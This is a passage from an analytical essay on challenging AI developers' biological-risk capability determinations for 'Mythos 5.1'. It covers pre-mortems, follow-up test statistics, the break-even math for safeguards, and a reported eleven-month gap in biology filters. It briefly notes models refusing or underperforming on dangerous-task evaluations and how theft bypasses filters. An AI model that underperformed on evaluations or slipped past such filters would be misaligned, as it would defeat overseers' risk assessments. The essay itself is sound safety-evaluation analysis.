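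| The final model had better judgment than the version the experts used | The weaknesses the experts found are just as bad in the final model | Anthropic suspects they were worse in the earlier version | Have experts compare both versions on harmless tasks |
| The team lacked only one specialist, in a field where the model was excellent | A model that can't replace most specialists can't replace the one a team needs | In June, Anthropic thought substitution might be possible in a few areas | Compare the model with leading specialists field by field |
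| The team already had its specialists, and the model made them more likely to succeed | Replacing scarce experts is the only help that matters | Anthropic expected Mythos 5 to materially increase an expert team's chances | Compare expert teams with and without the model on a harmless project |

### What assuming harm adds

The token budget was the reviewers' most detailed objection, but it makes a poor failure story. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 even though the model did well on the RNA test, so a higher score would probably not have changed the decision. A challenger who has to explain how the error led to harm should look for a flaw that would have changed it. For instance, the experts may have had too little time, or tools that were too simple, to draw original ideas out of the model. Anthropic writes that better tools and prompting reduce some of the weaknesses, but that the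 gaps in ideas and knowledge remain "even with persistent effort". It doesn't quantify that effort, so a challenger could reasonably ask how many hours it took and who did the work.

A determination can be correct without an outside assessment, so the lack of one is not a failure story by itself either. The challenger has to name a mistake that an outsider would have caught.

The exercise could plausibly produce the story about the single missing specialist. In June, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 on the grounds that it does not replace "most forms" of world-class expertise. But CB-2 is about replacing one specialist, which is all a team needs if it has recruited everyone else. If that specialist's field is among the few where Anthropic thought the model might be able to substitute for an expert, the determination could be false by its own wording.

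Anthropic may have a good answer, which is that a leading specialist also contributes judgment about the project as a whole, and the model's judgment was generally poor. However, the other members of the team might supply that judgment. A sensible first check of this story, which needs no new tests, would be for Anthropic to list the areas it had in mind and ask whether a team could realistically recruit for all the others.

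In the last story, the determination is true but the threshold is in the wrong place. Zvi worries that the revised wording of CB-2 covers only substitution for scarce experts and leaves out other routes to a novel weapon. CB-1 covers models that can "significantly help" people. If CB-2 used the same phrase for expert teams, Anthropic's own assessment in June would probably have put Mythos 5 above it. The reviewers asked only whether Mythos 5.1 crossed the threshold as written, so they had no reason to raise this problem.

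The best test for this story is a comparison of teams with and without the model. Anthropic ran a small one for Mythos 5 and found significant uplift. Seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. It reports no such comparison for Mythos 5.1. Its policy allows it to skip expensive trials for models that don't advance the frontier. Even after a large trial, Anthropic would still have to decide how much help is too much.

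The table doesn't prove that assuming harm helped produce these stories. They use facts that Anthropic disclosed, and a careful critic could have found them without imagining a disaster. Anyone who reconstructs a pre-mortem after reading the review also has an advantage over the reviewers.

The table alone also gives a one-sided picture, because it lists seven reasons to doubt the determination and none of the several reasons to accept it. No expert gave the model the top rating, and when Anthropic had its own science fellows try to design a dangerous agent with it, graders rated their plans only marginally feasible. The commentary on the system card also reports small gains on the model's other biology and chemistry benchmarks, such as from 42% to 46% in protein design, and a slight decline in understanding laboratory protocols. The reviewers could weigh evidence like this and conclude that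 the determination was probably right, but challengers can't reach that verdict during the exercise.

People inside Anthropic could have done much better than this reconstruction, because they could read the third chemist's conversations with the model and see whether the 0 reflected the model's ability, the questions or a refusal. Anthropic observed that the helpful-only version still occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks, though it did not think this affected its conclusions.

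### Safeguards despite the finding

Anthropic restricted both models' biology abilities even though it had judged them below CB-2. When it released Fable 5, it used a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. In August Anthropic narrowed the filter, which reduced these diversions by about 85% in its tests, but the filter still blocked professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, and only vetted users get direct access to Mythos 5.1.

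The filters make an error in the determination less harmful, because an attacker who uses Fable 5.1 still has to get past them even if the model is above CB-2. If the filters stop 19 of every 20 such attackers, they remove 95% of the additional risk from these attackers. The commentary on the system card goes further and treats the argument over the threshold as moot in this sense.

But the filters help least against the attackers that CB-2 is about. In June Anthropic wrote that a determined, highly sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biology abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model. It did not believe such attackers were making this a priority. A state that did steal the model would have the resources CB-2 assumes and would face no filters. The risk from that attacker depends on what the model can do and how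 well Anthropic protects it from theft.

Filters can also fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this happened between May 2025 and April 2026. According to a news report on Webull, Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that there could be similar gaps elsewhere. The model's own refusals also offer less protection than before. In tests with long conversations about biological weapons through Anthropic's programming interface, Fable 5.1 responded safely 73% of the time, down from 94% for Fable 5.

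Only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which runs to August, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. This is weak evidence that the determination on Mythos 5 was correct, because Anthropic released the model only in June and restricted its biology abilities from the start.

The error could also matter for Opus 5. As of August, Fable 5 sent blocked biology questions to this model, which Anthropic considers less capable in biology and protects less strictly. Yet Opus 5 had the best overall results on the RNA test until Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded them. One reason to believe that Opus 5 is below CB-2 is that the stronger Mythos models were judged to be below it. If that judgment is wrong, this reason no longer holds, and Anthropic would need to reassess Opus 5.

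## When should a finding reopen the determination?

A failure story is only a hypothesis, and a developer that reopened its determination for every story would never finish it. If the developer never reopened it, though, it would be wasting its challengers' time. The table lists five possible responses to a failure story.

| Response | What justifies it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the story, with reasons | Existing records contradict it, or the flaw would not have changed the conclusion | A challenger blames one-hour runs, but the logs show that runs lasted a week |
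| Run a test that would decide | The story fits the records, and the result could change what the developer does | Nobody knows whether the volunteers were still improving when the study ended |
| Widen the safety margin | The flaw is real, but the developer knows its size and the model is still below the limit | A larger token budget adds 10 points to the score, and the model was 25 points short |
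| Add safeguards as if the model had crossed the threshold | The harm the safeguards would be expected to prevent outweighs their cost | The deciding test takes three months, and the release is next week |
| Withdraw the determination | After checking, the developer is no longer confident enough that the model is below | Graders had marked refusals as failures, and the model passes once it stops refusing |

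A developer should reject a story only for a reason that another person can look up. Sounding far-fetched is a poor reason, because every route to a catastrophe sounds far-fetched. If, in a story, the threshold itself is at fault, the developer should pass the story to whoever sets the thresholds.

Withdrawing a determination is a smaller step than declaring that the model has reached the threshold, because the developer only goes back to saying that it can't rule this out. OpenAI did this with Astra before concluding that the model was at Critical.

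Developers have found flaws in their own tests without changing their conclusions. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. In one domain, it also hadn't designed its tests to establish the safety margin that its policy then called for. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and began to track such gaps. That judgment may have been right, but rerunning the tests with the missing techniques would have been more convincing.

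It helps to decide how to respond to each possible result before anyone sees the results. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* warns that people could improvise their response to a model with dangerous biological abilities, and that the danger is harder to observe and measure in biology than in cybersecurity.

### What a follow-up test changes

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its tests missed an ability, as in the earlier invented example for ranking explanations. It runs a follow-up test that detects a missed ability 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when there is none.

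Out of 1,000 such determinations, 50 would involve a missed ability, and the test would detect 40 of them. The other 950 would produce 95 false alarms. The probability of a missed ability after a positive result is therefore

40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

Of the 865 determinations that would get a negative result, 10 would have a missed ability, so a negative result lowers the probability of one to about 1%.

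After a positive result, the model is probably still below the threshold, but there is a 30% chance that it isn't. Few people would sign a determination with that chance of being wrong, so the developer should withdraw the determination until it has better evidence.

A test of ability can give a false alarm because it uses a proxy task, which a model may pass without being able to do the dangerous task. The model may also have seen the answers in training, or have had expert help that no attacker would get.

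A developer that wants to confirm a suspicion that a model has the ability should choose a test with few false alarms. Cutting false alarms from 10% to 1% would raise the probability after a positive result from 30% to 81%, whereas improving detection from 80% to 99% would raise it only to 34%. Detection matters more for ruling out a suspicion. With 99% detection, a negative result would leave a probability of less than 0.1% that the model has the ability. The developer could estimate both rates by trying the test on models that it already knows have or lack the ability.

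A second positive result would raise the probability from 30% to 77%, but only if the two tests produce false positives for different reasons. If leaked answers caused the first false positive, rerunning the same test would produce another.

The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of stories tested. If challengers come up with ten testable stories and each test independently has a 10% false-alarm rate, there is a 65% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.9¹⁰), even if the determination is completely sound. The developer should therefore plan a second, different test for any positive result. A negative result is evidence only against the story that was tested. For example, giving the model more tokens doesn't show whether the assessors pictured the wrong attacker.

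### When 5% is already enough

A developer doesn't need to believe that it made a mistake to have good reason to add safeguards. They are worthwhile if

p × h × r > c

where p is the probability that the ability was missed, h is the extra harm to expect each year if it was, r is the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and c is their yearly cost. The break-even probability is c ÷ (h × r).

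Suppose the safeguards cost $500 million a year, including the value of the legitimate research they block, and prevent 80% of the harm. Both numbers are invented. The table shows what the developer should do now, at 5%, and after each result of the follow-up test.

| Extra harm per year if the ability was missed | Break-even probability | Now (5%) | After a negative result (1%) | After a positive result (30%) |
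|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.6% | Add safeguards | Keep them | Keep them |
| $20 billion | 3.1% | Add safeguards | Remove them | Keep them |
| $5 billion | 12.5% | Release without them | No change | Add safeguards |
| $1 billion | 62.5% | Release without them | No change | No change |

The test can change the decision only in the two middle rows because, whatever the result, safeguards are worthwhile at the highest stakes and not at the lowest. In the second row, the developer should add safeguards first and test afterwards.

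The top row matches a published estimate. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes a rise in risk from lone attackers equivalent to 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. The estimate covers AI in general, so a single model would account for less of it, and the forecasters who reviewed it were highly uncertain.

Other estimates span a 400-fold range. According to Zvi, Anthropic's August report puts the high end for a catastrophe with a novel weapon at 1 in 50 per decade and cites estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. Zvi thinks the high end is too low and that even a 2% risk per decade would be extremely important to contain. Nobody can calculate a reliable break-even probability from a range that wide, but a developer can calculate what it would have to believe about the harm to justify a release. In this example, releasing the model without safeguards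 at a 5% probability makes sense only if a missed ability would add less than $12.5 billion a year in expected harm.

The developer also pays for most of the safeguards, while people outside the company would suffer most of the harm. A developer that counts only its own losses will set the break-even point too high.

A slow test doesn't by itself change the comparison, because the harm and the burden of safeguards both accumulate for as long as the test takes. The delay does matter if the developer can't reverse the release. A positive result comes too late once people have downloaded the model, so the developer should wait for the result before publishing the model.

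### How one broken step affects the whole argument

A defeater is "sustained" if people have investigated the doubt and it has held up. It then affects both the claim it targeted and the claims that depend on that one. In the cyber argument by Goemans and colleagues, the claim that the model poses no unacceptable risk depends on the claims that it would not give attackers uplift with conventional attacks and that it poses no risk of novel ones. If challengers establish that the evaluators used too small a token budget, the scores no longer show that the model lacks the skill, and the claim about conventional attacks loses its support. The claim about overall risk loses its support too, because the claim about novel attacks, though unaffected, can't support it alone.

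An unsupported conclusion may still be true, and the developer can repair the argument by running the tests with a larger budget. Until then, the developer should stop citing the conclusion.

Barrett and colleagues calculated how sure a developer has to be of each step. They took a fragment of this argument with seven parts, all of which must hold, and asked what it would take to be 95% sure of the whole. If the parts are independent, their probabilities multiply, so each one needs

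0.95^(1/7) ≈ 99.3%

They also used a more cautious method that adds up the doubts instead. If the total doubt is limited to 5%, each of the seven parts can have about 0.7%, so each again needs 99.3% confidence. Barrett and colleagues suspect that such confidence would be very hard to reach, especially for parts that involve predictions. A full argument has many more than seven parts, and with 30, each would need 99.8%.

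One serious doubt is therefore enough to undo the whole argument. If confidence in each of seven parts is 99.3% and the follow-up test lowers one of them to 70%, confidence in the whole falls from 95% to 67%. Even if the other six parts were certain, confidence in the whole could not exceed 70%.

Barrett and colleagues point out that confidence in a claim can be higher when several different arguments support it. If an argument has seven parts that must all hold, and each is 95% likely, the whole argument is only 70% likely to hold. But if two independent arguments are each 70% likely to be right, there is a 91% chance that at least one is. Adding safeguards gives the developer a second argument, that attackers can't use the ability even if the model has it. This only helps as much if the two arguments are independent. Someone who steals the model gets past the filters, so against a thief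 the developer has only the inability argument.

A developer can also make a weaker claim. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the claim that the chance of harm above a stated level is at most some percentage. It is easier to be confident in the second claim, but readers then have to decide whether the percentage is acceptable.

The people who decide on a release may have little technical background, so Barrett and colleagues recommend showing them confidence visually. A diagram that marks every claim that depends on the broken step would be harder to overlook than a paragraph of limitations. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* goes further by requiring decision-makers to state what they do not understand and whether it matters, and to demonstrate that they could revise their view. The paper includes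 tests of this, but nobody has taken them yet. A simple test would be to ask an executive, before the follow-up test of the model, which result would stop the release.

### What the rules require

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months under version 3.4 of its policy. Each report covers all publicly deployed models and discusses whether they have crossed the relevant thresholds, so Anthropic revisits every determination at least twice a year.

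Anthropic's experts draft the report and seek internal feedback on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. A pre-mortem would fit well here. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the feedback with the report and decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see the feedback afterwards. The policy doesn't require anyone to answer each objection in writing, so a good failure story could reach the chief executive and get no response.

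The policy also has Anthropic review past decisions, but the review covers changes to safeguards, models deployed internally between reports, and missed safety goals. It does not cover whether earlier capability determinations were correct. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a new analysis when it deploys a significantly more capable model, but not when someone finds a flaw in the assessment of an old one.

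External review is compulsory only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A report about CB-2 therefore doesn't trigger a review, however close the model is to the CB-2 threshold. A mistaken finding that a model is below the AI research threshold would also remove the requirement for external review. The Trust can close this gap by requesting a review of any report.

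When a review takes place, the reviewers have 30 days and may publish their disagreements. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the reviewers.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument in February that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic gave METR some non-public material, and METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR then wrote a second version of its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make, and reached the same conclusion. METR was judging the argument, so Anthropic's claim could still have been true.

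According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company introduced safety cases in November 2026 and now requires a review before staff start using a research model and again before the model is released. Each review is a natural point for a pre-mortem. After release, a developer also needs a rule for when new evidence reopens the case.

The European Union's code of practice requires developers that sign it to update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their justification for accepting the model's risks. Undermining a justification in this way is close to what a sustained defeater does. Better evaluation methods can be reason enough to update, even if the model hasn't changed. For their most capable models, developers generally have to update the report at least every six months anyway.

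California's SB 53 is less specific. Large developers must review their safety framework at least once a year and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified model. They set their own criteria for updating the framework.

### Two real revisions

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, although it had not determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic had found that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but had warned that its next models might.

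Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that adding the safeguards early let the company test and improve them before they were essential. These "ASL-3" safeguards, meant to stop sophisticated attackers other than states, included filters on dangerous questions and answers and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic kept the option of removing them if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. This is the second row of the table of stakes, with safeguards first and more testing afterwards.

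The decision also had fairly minor drawbacks. Anthropic's early tests suggested that the filters needed only moderately more computing, and the company aimed them narrowly at weapons-related work, though they would occasionally block a legitimate question. Precaution would have been harder to justify if it had meant shelving the model.

Anthropic took a similar precaution in February 2026. Although it had placed Claude Opus 4.6 below the threshold for automating AI research, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had committed to do when it released the previous model.

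The August 2026 revision followed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological filters. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people working through outside vendors exchanged some 133 million messages with the models during the gap. A setting meant only for internal use had disabled the filters and the logging, so no monitoring system could have detected the problem. The February risk report had not included the platforms these workers used at all. In a pre-mortem, the unwritten assumption would have been that the filters covered all traffic.

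Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 of them, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk.

Even so, it changed its estimate of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", because the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely. This was sensible, because a gap that lasted eleven months is evidence about how well the company finds such gaps, even if nobody took advantage of this one. Similarly, if a challenger finds that graders marked refusals as failures in one test, the assessors should have less confidence in the other tests those graders scored.

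The size of the revision is hard to judge because, as Zvi notes, "very low", "low" and "medium" risk have no strict definitions. The revision concerned safeguards, and nobody had found that the models could do more than Anthropic thought, so it doesn't show that Anthropic would withdraw a capability determination in the same way.

The same report raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic believed that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but recent incidents had made it less certain. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review this part of the report, with access to internal documents. In 24 minutes, the model produced criticisms that Anthropic called fair, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the criticisms with the report without first addressing them in more detail. Developers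 may soon be able to get objections like these within minutes, even though answering them still takes weeks.

### Do assessors read uncertain evidence as "not crossed"?

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that thresholds like CB-2 are biased toward the conclusion that a model has not crossed them. Nobody can ethically test whether a model could help make a weapon from start to finish, so all the evidence comes from proxies. Assessors need evidence covering almost the entire process to conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, but they only have to point to one part that is missing or uncertain to conclude that it has not. The post stresses that this can happen without bad faith, and gives the Mythos 5 determination as an example.

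Some of this asymmetry is justified. If building a weapon takes five steps and the model really can't help with one of them, the model alone can't get an attacker to a finished weapon. But it is a mistake to treat a step that nobody could test as a step the model failed. Anthropic came close to making this mistake in June when it listed the lack of laboratory checks on Mythos 5's designs alongside the model's weaknesses.

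Turning a probability into a verdict can also cause the bias. Suppose assessors are 80% sure that the model can handle each of the five steps, and the doubts are independent. The chance that it can handle all of them is 33% (0.8⁵), so "not crossed" is the best guess. But 33% is far more than the 5% that justified safeguards in two of the four cases above. If the developer adds safeguards only after a verdict of "crossed", it will release many models without the safeguards they should have.

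In a safety case, the burden of proof is reversed, because the claim of safety holds only if every part of it does. Anthropic's policy in May 2025 worked the same way, requiring stronger safeguards for a model that had reached a threshold and for one that Anthropic had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below it. This answered the charge well, but the current wording of CB-1 and CB-2 has no such clause.

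Developers have sometimes taken precautions while the evidence was uncertain, as when Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 and OpenAI added them to ChatGPT agent. Anthropic also restricted Mythos 5. Zvi, writing about the August report and not in reply to the post, expects the leading companies to treat an obviously risky model as if it had crossed a threshold. The post's author accepts that Anthropic protected Mythos 5, but objects that it did so at its own discretion. A company under more commercial pressure could choose not to without breaking any commitment.

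In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 is probably below CB-2, which is some evidence against a strong bias. But they judged the same proxies against the same threshold, so they could share the bias the post describes.

Changing the threshold may matter more than how assessors read the evidence. Zvi expects companies to modify a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. According to The Next Web, CB-2 used to cover models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and the August report says that Anthropic's models may give such attackers significant uplift without meeting the new wording. Anthropic said it changed the wording to track the threat more closely. Even if the new wording does so, evidence that might once have put a model over the threshold no longer does, and challenging the tests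 would not reveal this.

The post proposes adding warning levels between the existing thresholds. Each would depend on something a developer can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model or how often they have to correct it. The developer would commit in advance to the result that triggers more protection, so incomplete evidence would count in favor of caution. The author admits to lacking the expertise to define the levels and accepts that they would still require judgment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, similarly describes its biosafety threshold as a point that may call for further assessment, stronger safeguards or both.

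If the levels are too low, every new model would trigger them, and developers would soon rewrite or ignore them. A pre-mortem could help to choose better levels, since challengers already have to name a measurement and agree on what each result would mean. Developers could also make a simpler change right away by recording whether the model succeeded, failed or was never tested on each step in the threat model, and not counting untested steps as failures.
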